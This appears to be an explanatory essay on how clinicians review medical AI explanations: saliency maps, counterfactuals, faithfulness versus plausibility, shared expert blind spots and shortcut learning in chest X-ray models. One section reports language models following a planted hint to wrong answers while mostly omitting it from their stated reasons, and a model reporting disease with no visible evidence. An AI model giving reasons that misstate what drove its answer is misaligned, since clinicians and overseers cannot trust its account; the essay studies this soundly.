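# When expert domain knowledge misleads people reviewing model explanations

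## What are experts asked to judge when they review a model's explanation?

Some software that diagnoses patients from medical images also gives an explanation, meaning anything it shows the user as the reason for its output. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), a study of how radiologists reason, reports that more than 35 AI devices for chest X-rays had clearance from the US regulator by early 2026. In a typical case, a radiologist opens the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough. Next to it, the screen shows the word "pneumonia" and a second copy of the X-ray, with a red patch over the part of the lower right lung that influenced the model most. The patch is meant to help the radiologist decide whether to trust the diagnosis.

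In a lung-cancer study, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists looked at 912 CT images with overlays marking the regions the model had highlighted. They considered whether the marked regions matched significant tumour areas, whether the model had missed a worrying region, and whether it had highlighted something irrelevant. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% without the overlays to 99.9% with them, and they read about 25% faster. Some of that gain may come from seeing every scan twice, since the reading with overlays always came second. To answer all three questions, the radiologists compared the overlay with what they already believed about the scan. They had no way to check whether the overlay described what the model computed.

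### How the explanations are made

The red patch is a saliency map, a coloured overlay on the parts of an image that reportedly influenced the model most. The dominant technique is Grad-CAM. Of the 127 studies in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, 47 reported some method of explanation, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM.

A typical image classifier reduces an X-ray to a coarse grid of internal measurements before it computes a score for each disease. The network trained for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) has a grid of 10 by 10 cells, with 1,024 measurements in each. Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if each measurement rose slightly, and uses the results as weights. It then adds up the weighted measurements in each cell and discards the negative totals.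 Stretching the grid over the X-ray gives the highlighted patch. Another common method, LIME, blanks out random combinations of image pieces, a thousand times in this study, and fits a simple formula that gives each piece a weight. A third, SHAP, divides the difference between the score for this image and the scores for a set of background images among the pixels.

A saliency map shows which part of an image mattered to the model, but not what about that part mattered. A highlighted patch over the lower right lung could reflect pneumonia or just as easily a skin fold. In networks that average the grid before scoring, Chapagai and colleagues point out that the values of the full map add up to the disease score itself, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so the map is not a second opinion on the diagnosis. The map can also miss the finding. On a set of Stanford X-rays, the brightest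 point of the better network's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings, while other radiologists who marked a single point hit it 88.8% of the time. Maps can also be unstable, and *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that harmless noise in a heart tracing can move the highlighted segment while the prediction stays the same.

A counterfactual image, a copy of the X-ray altered just enough to change the model's output, comes closer to showing what the model responds to. The method in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The method gradually changes the code to lower the disease score, rebuilding the X-ray at each step. If the score depends on the size of the heart, the viewer sees the heart shrink. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals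 on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists tried this on 240 predictions, half of them false alarms. Compared with ordinary saliency maps, the counterfactuals raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Their confidence in the false alarms barely changed, so the images did not help them spot errors.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that methods like this explain one black box with another. The heart may shrink because the classifier responds to heart size, or because the image generator tends to change hearts. Their method uses no generator. It starts with an image the model called healthy, finds a similar one it called diseased, and identifies the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the "diseased" output. It then moves pixels in the first image towards those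 values until the output flips. The result need not look like disease to a doctor. Someone auditing the model wants to know if a meaningless smudge is enough to produce "tumour". Counterfactuals made with a generator can also help with auditing. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, used theirs to detect a classifier's reliance on shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data for a reason that will not hold elsewhere, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray.

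Explanation by similar cases is rarer; only two of the 127 oral-cancer studies used it. The system retrieves earlier images that resemble the present one and shows them as grounds for its conclusion. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared the two formats in an experiment with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Some explanations pointed to a region of the X-ray, and others drew on similar images from earlier exams, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* A doctor can learn from such cases which images the system treats as alike, but not in what respect. The system may match two X-rays because both patients have pneumonia or because both images were taken with the same portable machine.

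Written rationales come from language models, many of which now accept images as well as text. A rationale can include a finding, its location in the left or right lung, and the reasons it suggests one disease over another, which gives a specialist far more to check than a coloured patch. But the model generates the rationale as it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the answer.

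### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to the person reading it. Earlier work had often treated the two as one property.

Suppose a hospital puts a small metal letter in the corner of every X-ray from its portable machine, which is used for the sickest patients, and a model learns to output "pneumonia" whenever the letter is there. A heat map that highlights the letter is faithful but implausible, while a written rationale that describes a cloudy area in the right lower lung is plausible but unfaithful, even if the cloudy area is real and the patient does have pneumonia. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) derives this last point from the standard definitions.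 Suppose a second model does respond to cloudiness in the lung but has mistaken a skin fold for infection. A heat map that highlights the fold is faithful and looks plausible, but the diagnosis is wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes that a faithful account of a wrong output does not ensure that the reader will reject the output.

The radiologist can see directly whether an explanation is plausible, but she can only infer whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that people cannot judge faithfulness because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that testing faithfulness requires an intervention, in which someone removes or changes a stated reason and sees whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding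 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that even this result is indirect evidence that rests on its own assumptions.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran interventions of this kind on three leading models of 2025. The models answered 100 medical exam questions and gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The team then blanked out the reasons one at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. That figure probably understates how much the reasons mattered, since a model can often reach the same answer from the remaining clues. A second test gave clearer evidence that stated reasons can omit what influenced an answer. When the team added a hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their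 reasons, and Claude mentioned it in about half the cases.

Specialists can give good marks to reasoning from a model that often reports disease without seeing the evidence for it. In the CheXthought study, three radiologists scored written reasoning about 300 chest X-rays without knowing the source of each text. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model from Google, averaged 4.13 out of 5, against 4.81 for texts by human readers. Sharma and colleagues also blacked out the region of the X-ray where the disease should have been visible, and MedGemma still reported the disease in 47.4% of cases. With no image at all, it reported disease every time. The ratings and the blackout test used different X-rays, so nobody has shown that any particular well-rated text was groundless. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the images removed.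 It outscored radiologists on questions it had not seen in training, and some of its descriptions of X-rays it never received were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

Plausibility also depends on the reader, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) includes the user's knowledge and bias in its definition. Specialists judge an explanation by the signs their field already recognizes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* calls explanations most useful when they match features that endoscopists already know, but also warns that explanations can look convincing without being faithful.

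Many evaluations measure only how well an explanation matches known signs. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 heat maps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility, but all 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the ratings don't show whether maps for wrong answers would have looked worse. Chapagai and colleagues compared right and wrong answers, using how strongly the map concentrates on the chest as a crude measure of plausibility. At the hospital that supplied the training data, this measure was about as good as chance at separating correct findings from false ones (0.484 for one network and 0.524 for the other, where 0.5 is chance). The models' own confidence did somewhat better, at 0.646 and 0.660. No radiologists took part, and they might be able to learn more from the maps than this measure captures.

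### Four cases

Whether expert knowledge helps the reviewer depends on whether a feature is valid and whether it is familiar. A feature is valid if it predicts the outcome in new data. Establishing this requires an outcome check, which tests the feature against what later happened or was measured, not against expert opinion. A feature is familiar if the field recognises it and connects it with the diagnosis.

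| | Familiar to the field | Unfamiliar to the field |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Air between lung and chest wall, as a sign of a collapsed lung. The expert approves, correctly. | A tissue texture that pathologists do not grade but that predicts which cancers return. The risk is wrongful rejection. |
| **Invalid** | A chest tube, as a sign of a collapsed lung. The risk is wrongful acceptance. | A hospital's letter in the corner of the X-ray, as a sign of pneumonia. The expert objects, correctly. |

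Wrongful acceptance means that a reviewer approves an output or feature that is wrong. This can happen when a model uses chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs. Doctors insert the tube to drain the trapped air, so tubes and collapsed lungs go together in old hospital records, but a patient whose lung has just collapsed has no tube yet. A heat map over the tube may also cover the place where the air would be, so a radiologist could easily conclude that the model was right for the right reason. However, one of the two radiologists in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* suspected that the model was using the tube.

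Wrongful rejection means that a reviewer overrules an output or feature that is right. The tissue texture in the table is a hypothetical case: a pathologist sees a map highlight an area that no textbook mentions and concludes that the model is wrong. She would be right to make the same objection to the letter in the corner, and a valid unfamiliar feature and a meaningless one can look alike to her. A poor explanation can also do harm when the model is right. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), users performed worse when a correct AI answer came with an explanation full of inaccuracies.

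### Different causes of the same error

Suppose the radiologist approves a model's diagnosis of pneumonia, but the patient does not have it. She may have seen a clear lung but accepted the diagnosis because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence. Or she may have shown confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and credit what fits an existing belief. In that case, she suspected pneumonia as soon as she read about the cough, took a patch in the expected place as support and overlooked signs against the diagnosis. She may also never have learned that this particular shadow is harmless, which would explain the mistake without any bias.

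The record shows the same approval whichever error led to it, but different errors need different fixes. Removing the model's advice would prevent the first error but might not prevent the other two. Teaching her about the shadow would prevent only the last. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the model is not showing automation bias, but she may be showing confirmation bias, which can lead her to approve or reject. Experiments have measured how often doctors follow wrong advice, but those counts alone do not identify the cause.

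*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) describes a related habit, "explanation confirmation bias", in which readers may judge a saliency map by whether it matches their own intuition about what is relevant. In the study, 136 online participants answered questions about short texts with an AI's help, and those who trusted the AI less tended to score better. However, the AI was wrong half the time by design, which favored participants who distrusted it, and the participants were not selected for expertise.

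### Why ask specialists at all?

People usually hope that explanations will earn health workers' trust and make the model's decisions transparent. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) rejects these hopes for current methods. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reviews such criticisms and defends the need for explanations.

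The better argument for having a specialist review an explanation is that she knows relevant facts that the data doesn't contain. A model can score very well at the hospital that trained it because of a shortcut, and testing it on more patients from that hospital won't expose the problem, since the shortcut works on them too. A radiologist knows that portable X-ray machines are used for patients too ill to stand, that a chest tube is inserted after the diagnosis, and that a metal letter on an X-ray cannot cause an infection. Similar knowledge let physicians object to a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, when those patients had survived because they received prompt intensive care. An engineer without clinical training could look at the same heat map and miss all of this.

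Specialists can apply their knowledge of how hospitals produce images and records, and of what can cause what, to a feature they have never seen before. Knowing what a disease usually looks like gives them much less guidance about such a feature.

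## Why would experts in one field miss the same things?

A hospital that doubts one radiologist's opinion of a heat map can ask another. The second opinion helps to the extent that the two radiologists make different mistakes. If both learned the same signs from the same books, they may have a shared blind spot, a kind of case that reviewers with the same training tend to get wrong together. When both misjudge such a case in the same way, their agreement will look like confirmation.

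### Searching for one thing and missing another

In 2013, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, in five sets of CT images. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of them had looked directly at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) discusses this experiment in a review of 14 papers on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task.

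What people notice depends partly on what they are looking for. In laboratory tests, people who tracked black shapes on a screen noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, while people who tracked white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. Two reviewers who are looking for the same thing will therefore tend to miss the same things.

Drew and colleagues also gave the task to 25 people without medical training, and all 25 missed the gorilla, so the result does not show that expertise blinds people. The radiologists' shared task is enough to explain why they missed it. In a later experiment by Williams and colleagues, which was closer to medical practice, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists failed to report the mass, and 15 failed to report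 the nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans a radiologist read each week predicted who would miss them.

A reviewer's instructions could have the same effect. Someone asked whether a highlighted patch matches the tumour is looking for the tumour, and may miss a chest tube under the patch. Hults and colleagues suggest adding reviewers with different expectations or goals. They also caution that most of the medical studies cannot prove inattentional blindness, partly because a participant who spots one odd object starts looking for others.

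### A familiar answer that stops the search

Chess is a cleaner test of whether knowledge itself can hinder experts, because ratings measure skill precisely and a position can have a provably best solution. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed 34 strong players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position had a five-move solution that all young players learn, the "smothered mate", and a less familiar one that took three moves. Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter.

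All six grandmasters found the three-move win. So did three of the six international masters and two of the 11 masters, but none of the 11 candidate masters, the lowest rank tested. The players who failed then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible, and all of them found the three-move win. The familiar smothered mate had kept them from seeing it the first time.

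To measure this effect, the team gave the altered position to weaker players who had not seen the original. Masters who saw the position with the familiar answer did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker who saw it without that answer. With a gap that large, the weaker player almost never beats the stronger one.

The players who missed the shorter win spent about as long looking for it as those who found it, typically eight or nine seconds. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a follow-up with eye tracking, in which candidate masters said they were looking for alternatives while their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate. The proposed mechanism is that recognising a situation activates stored knowledge about it, which then steers attention towards whatever fits that knowledge, so the search for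 alternatives turns up more support for the first idea.

A radiologist who sees a patch in the expected place could go through the same process and sincerely believe she has considered other diagnoses. But unlike a wrong diagnosis, the smothered mate was a sound solution. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* that all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. A chess expert can see a blunder by thinking a few moves ahead, but a radiologist may have no comparable way to discover from the image alone that a familiar diagnosis is wrong.

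The effect shrank as skill rose, and players weaker than candidate masters also failed on the original position, so the experts were never worse than beginners. But they shared an error that their peers did not anticipate. Twelve other experts, after seeing both solutions, predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none did.

### Forcing a familiar explanation onto an unfamiliar case

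Sometimes none of the explanations an expert knows fits the case. Hults and colleagues mention a patient diagnosed with tuberculosis who died of an undetected lymphoma. The lymphoma may have been missed because the cancerous cells in a lymph node looked like a typical case of tuberculosis.

In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) offers a theory of such errors. An unfamiliar case resembles familiar ones on the surface but has a different cause. The expert picks the best match from the explanations she knows, when she should conclude that none applies. This feels the same as ordinary recognition, so she has no doubts to prompt a check. If she does check, she reasons with the same concepts and produces a better argument for the wrong answer. Her standing discourages others from objecting, and if the outcome becomes known only years later, she does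 not learn from it. Mars's main example is the physicists and mathematicians who built financial risk models before the 2008 crash.

The theory explains why telling experts to think harder might not help, but Mars presents no new experiments. Mars also claims that experts at the edge of their field reliably do worse than novices, but the older evidence for this is weak. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study in which deep changes to the rules of bridge disrupted experts more than novices, yet the experts still played better. In another study, waitresses and bartenders did worse than other people at judging the water level in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication found that people with such experience did better.

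### Common textbooks, categories and labels

These mental habits can lead experts in one field to make the same errors because professions try to teach all their members the same things. To estimate a child's bone age, for example, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the hand with the pictures in a medical atlas and chooses the closest match. If the atlas is a poor guide to some group of children, everyone who uses it will misjudge them in the same direction. Reporting categories can have a similar effect. A system that sorts chest X-rays into 14 diseases has no category for a sign that belongs to none of them, so the sign will be missing from the records that later models and trainees learn from.

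Both examples come from tools in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), an 11-month study of how radiologists with management roles at a large US hospital evaluated five AI products. All five had impressive published accuracy but disappointed in the hospital's own trials. While looking for the reason, the managers began to question the "ground truth", the reference labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model.

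For three of the five tools, the developers' labels were radiologists' opinions. The bone-age tool's score of 0.989, where 1 is perfect, measured how well it matched the average judgment of three paediatric radiologists. One manager asked of such labels, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" These labels are called "ground truth", a term that once implied more than an expert's interpretation of an image. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* notes that in remote sensing it has meant direct measurement on the ground, in contrast to interpreting an image taken from a distance.

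Taking the consensus of several labellers removes individual slips but preserves any mistake they share. A model tested against those labels is then marked correct for repeating the shared mistake and wrong for avoiding it. A similar problem arose in the hospital's trial of a mammogram tool. The tool's developers had used biopsy results, which provide a check on the outcome, although a pathologist can also mistakenly read a biopsy as benign. The hospital mostly compared the tool with a single radiologist's reading. This comparison could not show which was right when the two disagreed, and one manager recalled many cases where the radiologist was wrong.

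### How much is another opinion worth?

The cost of shared error can be calculated. Suppose N reviewers each estimate the probability of cancer, and their errors are equally large on average. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical squared size, by N. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r, the average has a variance (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times that of a single reviewer. The panel is then worth this many independent reviewers:

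N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Five reviewers with a correlation (r) of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent reviewers. Adding more people soon helps very little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. At that correlation, even fifty reviewers count as fewer than two independent ones.

You can't tell from a single correlation which cases the reviewers miss together. Suppose five reviewers check a set of cases that all contain something to find. In 10% of the cases, the sign contradicts what the field teaches, and each reviewer misses it with probability 0.9. In the rest, each reviewer misses it with probability 0.1. Within each kind of case, the reviewers err independently.

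| | Sign contradicts teaching | Other cases | All cases | All cases, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer misses | 90% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| Majority of five miss | 99.1% | 0.9% | 10.7% | 4.4% |
| All five miss | 59% | 0.001% | 5.9% | 0.02% |

Each reviewer misses 18% of cases overall, but that rate doesn't show whether they miss the same ones. If their errors were independent, all five would miss the same case about 2 times in 10,000. Here they do so about 590 times in 10,000, almost always when the sign contradicts what they were taught. Majority voting works well on the other cases, but on the contradictory ones it raises the error rate from 90% to 99.1%.

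The correlation between any two reviewers in this example is about 0.39, so by the formula the five are equivalent to roughly two independent reviewers. That estimate is still too high for judging how often everyone misses the same case. Two independent reviewers with the same 18% error rate would both miss only 3.2% of cases, and the five all miss a case more often than that.

Adding a sixth reviewer with the same training would lower the rate of unanimous misses from 5.9% to 5.3%. An outsider who misses 30% of every kind of case would lower it to 1.8%, despite being less accurate overall than the specialists. These rates are invented, and the benefit depends on the outsider's errors being unrelated to the specialists' errors.

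### What two radiologists miss together

Norway's breast screening programme has recorded two radiologists' independent judgments of every mammogram. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed screening results for 487,118 women. Each radiologist scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more from either sent the case to a consensus discussion.

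The programme detected 3,024 cancers at screening, and for 697 of them (23%) only one radiologist had given a suspicious score. Another 911 women had an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. Both radiologists had scored 735 of these women as normal, and suspicions about another 117 had been dismissed in the consensus discussion.

By a rough calculation, both radiologists missed the same visible cancers about three times as often as independent errors would predict. Each radiologist missed about 13% of the detected cancers that the other had flagged. If each had also missed 13% of the cancers that the other missed, as independence implies, both would have missed only about 52. Many of the 735 interval cancers had not yet appeared on the mammogram, but Martiniussen and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which 20% to 25% of interval cancers were visible in hindsight.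 At that rate, both radiologists would have missed about 150 to 180 visible cancers. The correlation between their errors would be around 0.2, making the pair worth about 1.7 independent readers.

Hindsight probably inflates this estimate, since a tumour is easier to find when you know the woman has cancer. The estimate also doesn't show that training caused the shared misses, because some tumours are faint and any two people would tend to miss them.

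Specialists also disagree often, which is evidence that their errors are partly independent. In Norway, only one of the two radiologists had suspected cancer in nearly a quarter of the detected cases, so the second reading helped catch cancers that one radiologist alone could have missed. At the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, experts could not agree on the edges of a brain tumour.

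However, reviewers can disagree often and still share a blind spot. In the worked example, at least one of the five reviewers disagrees with the others in 41% of cases, but when they are unanimous, they are wrong 10% of the time. A better test would be to follow up the unanimous cases and compare the number of joint errors with the number expected if the reviewers' errors were independent. A match would be strong evidence against the idea that training produces shared blind spots.

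### Do models miss what doctors miss?

Comparing doctors with models helps to show whether doctors miss the same things because the signs are faint or because their training was similar. If a tumour is barely visible, a model should have trouble detecting it too. But a model might detect a clear sign that doctors have learned to ignore. The comparison is imperfect because models often learn from doctors' labels.

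The evidence from mammograms is mixed. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on cancers that both radiologists in a double-reading programme had missed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites that work as evidence of "a partly shared blind spot", since lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. It adds that reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require developers to measure this overlap.

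In Denmark, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 screenings. Of roughly 557 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the AI had flagged 126 or 117, depending on its threshold, and the first radiologists had flagged 39. At its ordinary false-alarm rate, the AI would have flagged only about 14 of them by chance. Of the cancers found at screening, the AI flagged 1,166 or 1,156 and the first radiologists flagged 1,252. Sorting cancers this way exaggerates both gaps, because a cancer counts as found at screening only if radiologists caught it. Still, the AI flagged many women whose cancer had been missed in screening by radiologists.

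Size does not explain all of the difference. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either AI or people had caught, but not both. The cancers that people missed had a median size of 21 mm, compared with 9 mm for those that AI missed. Radiologists often described the tumours as hard to see or blurred at the edges, so people may have overlooked large but indistinct ones.

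*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 2,133 written cases. A physician included the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases overall, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. The physicians' and models' misses therefore overlapped, though far from completely. When both members of a pair were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely to name the same wrong disease than two models were.

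Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. This may be partly because the models made different errors, but those two models were also more accurate than the average physician. The main results do not include how often two physicians missed the same case, which would be the most direct comparison. However, individual physicians left out the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases and groups of five in only 22%, so physicians' errors were at least partly independent.

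Outside medicine, the overlap varies widely:

- On AI safety judgments, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, against 0.60 between two models.
- *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the majority vote of 48 senior experts on 89 management pitches. Both were wrong on 20, close to the 19 that independent errors would produce.
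- In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' errors were positively correlated. The researchers tried to make the models err differently by changing their instructions, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 attempts.

The medical comparisons also differ in how well they could detect a mistaken belief shared across the profession. The mammogram studies could check readings against cancers that doctors later diagnosed. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians wrote the cases and supplied the correct answers, and a panel of medical professionals vetted them. If the physicians and the panel all shared a mistaken belief, it would be in the answer key, and a model that avoided the mistake would lose a point.

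## Can experts tell from an explanation that a model relies on the wrong feature?

### How shortcuts came to light in chest X-ray models

X-ray technicians put a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and these tokens differ between hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that a network can recognise a hospital partly from its token. If pneumonia is common at that hospital, the network can predict the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone. The team first noticed a problem when they tested pneumonia models on X-rays from other hospitals, before they had looked at any explanations.

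One model was trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, it had an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC fell to 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data, and to 0.805 and 0.733 when the two original hospitals were tested separately. The model probably did so well on the combined X-rays because 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

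To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but varied how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are rough, but the stronger shortcut clearly raised the model's score at the hospitals it was trained on without improving it in Indiana.

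The saliency maps came later and explained a different network, which the team had trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The maps highlighted the metal token, but covering the token would not have solved the problem, because about 36 of 49 regions in a typical NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty. The researchers found another clue by looking through the X-rays themselves. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency pictures with inverted colours, so that air looked white.

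COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Several teams had trained them on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so the models could use any difference between the sources to predict the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way, with 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. On X-rays from Spain, the models lost half their predictive performance.

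Saliency maps suggested that the COVID-19 models relied partly on features outside the lungs. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the left-right markers on the X-rays, and they also highlighted arrows that someone had drawn on the published images. Knowing how radiologists work helped in interpreting the maps, which also highlighted the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19. The researchers tested the effect of the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray, which changed the models' output more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

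In both studies, outside data revealed the failure, and explanations helped identify the cause. But a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 everywhere, a model could use sex as a shortcut and still pass the outside test. A model could likewise detect collapsed lungs by relying on chest tubes, which doctors everywhere use to treat them. An explanation might be the only warning of such a shortcut.

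Other shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness and contrast, have no specific location for a saliency map to mark. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays and found that positive and negative images differed in these ways in the one collection released by computer scientists. It found no such shortcuts in the three collections curated by medical professionals. Medical expertise may therefore be especially useful for curating data before anyone trains a model.

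### A signal that radiologists do not see

Radiologists widely believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks' AUC on X-rays was between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

The team then tried to find out what the networks were using, but mostly just ruled out possible explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. The networks still did well after the researchers removed the information about bone density, and even after they filtered the images until no anatomy was visible. The networks usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps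 highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine did about as well, which is evidence against the explanation that hospitals take X-rays of different racial groups in different ways. However, two patients on the same machine can still be in different positions or receive different exposures, and Gichoya and colleagues only presume that the imaging process did not depend on race, so their experiments do not establish the cause.

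The study's networks were trained specifically to predict race, so it does not show that a pneumonia detector uses race. If a detector did, a radiologist would have no visible sign of race to look for, and a saliency map highlighting the lungs would not help her tell whether the detector was relying on race or infection.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Nobody knows every feature that a real model relies on, so we can't count how many a reviewer has missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, solved this problem by planting spurious features in the training images. They took X-rays of children's hands and added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. Models trained on these images learned to answer "pre-puberty" whenever the tag appeared. The team trained other models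 on images with a pair of stripes or a blurred background instead, and did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a model depended on the shortcut, the researchers added it to images the model had placed in other classes. The model counted as dependent if more than 85% of its answers switched to the shortcut's class. A clean model had to switch less than 10% of the time for each of the three shortcuts.

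The experiment covered three families of explanation:

- Saliency maps, made with four different methods.
- Concept activation, which measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a concept. The user has to choose the concept and supply example images of it, such as pictures of wrists or hospital tags.
- Training-point ranking, which lists the training images that most influenced the present output.

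A reviewer who suspects the tag can give the model a tagged image and see whether the saliency map highlights the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with a perfect map of the feature, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. On hand X-rays, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. For background blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21. Concept activation also detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it detected blur poorly.

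A reviewer who has never thought of the tag may look only at images without it. On those images, one saliency method, guided backpropagation, produced very similar maps for models that relied on the tag and models that didn't (0.75), which would give her no reason to worry. The other three methods produced maps that were only weakly alike (0.35 to 0.39). The paper still counts this as a failure, and for a reviewer it probably would be, because she normally has only one model and no clean copy to compare it with, so she can't tell that its maps are unusual. Concept activation didn't reveal the problem either, because the scores for ordinary concepts such as the wrist and finger joints were similar in both kinds of model.

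Saliency maps also produced false alarms. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from clean models, which ignored the tag, had a similarity score of 0.46 to 0.61 with the perfect map of the tag. On dog photographs, the simplest method's maps matched the tag slightly better for clean models (0.76) than for models that relied on it (0.71). A reviewer who knows that hospital tags are a common shortcut could therefore reject a sound model. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms.

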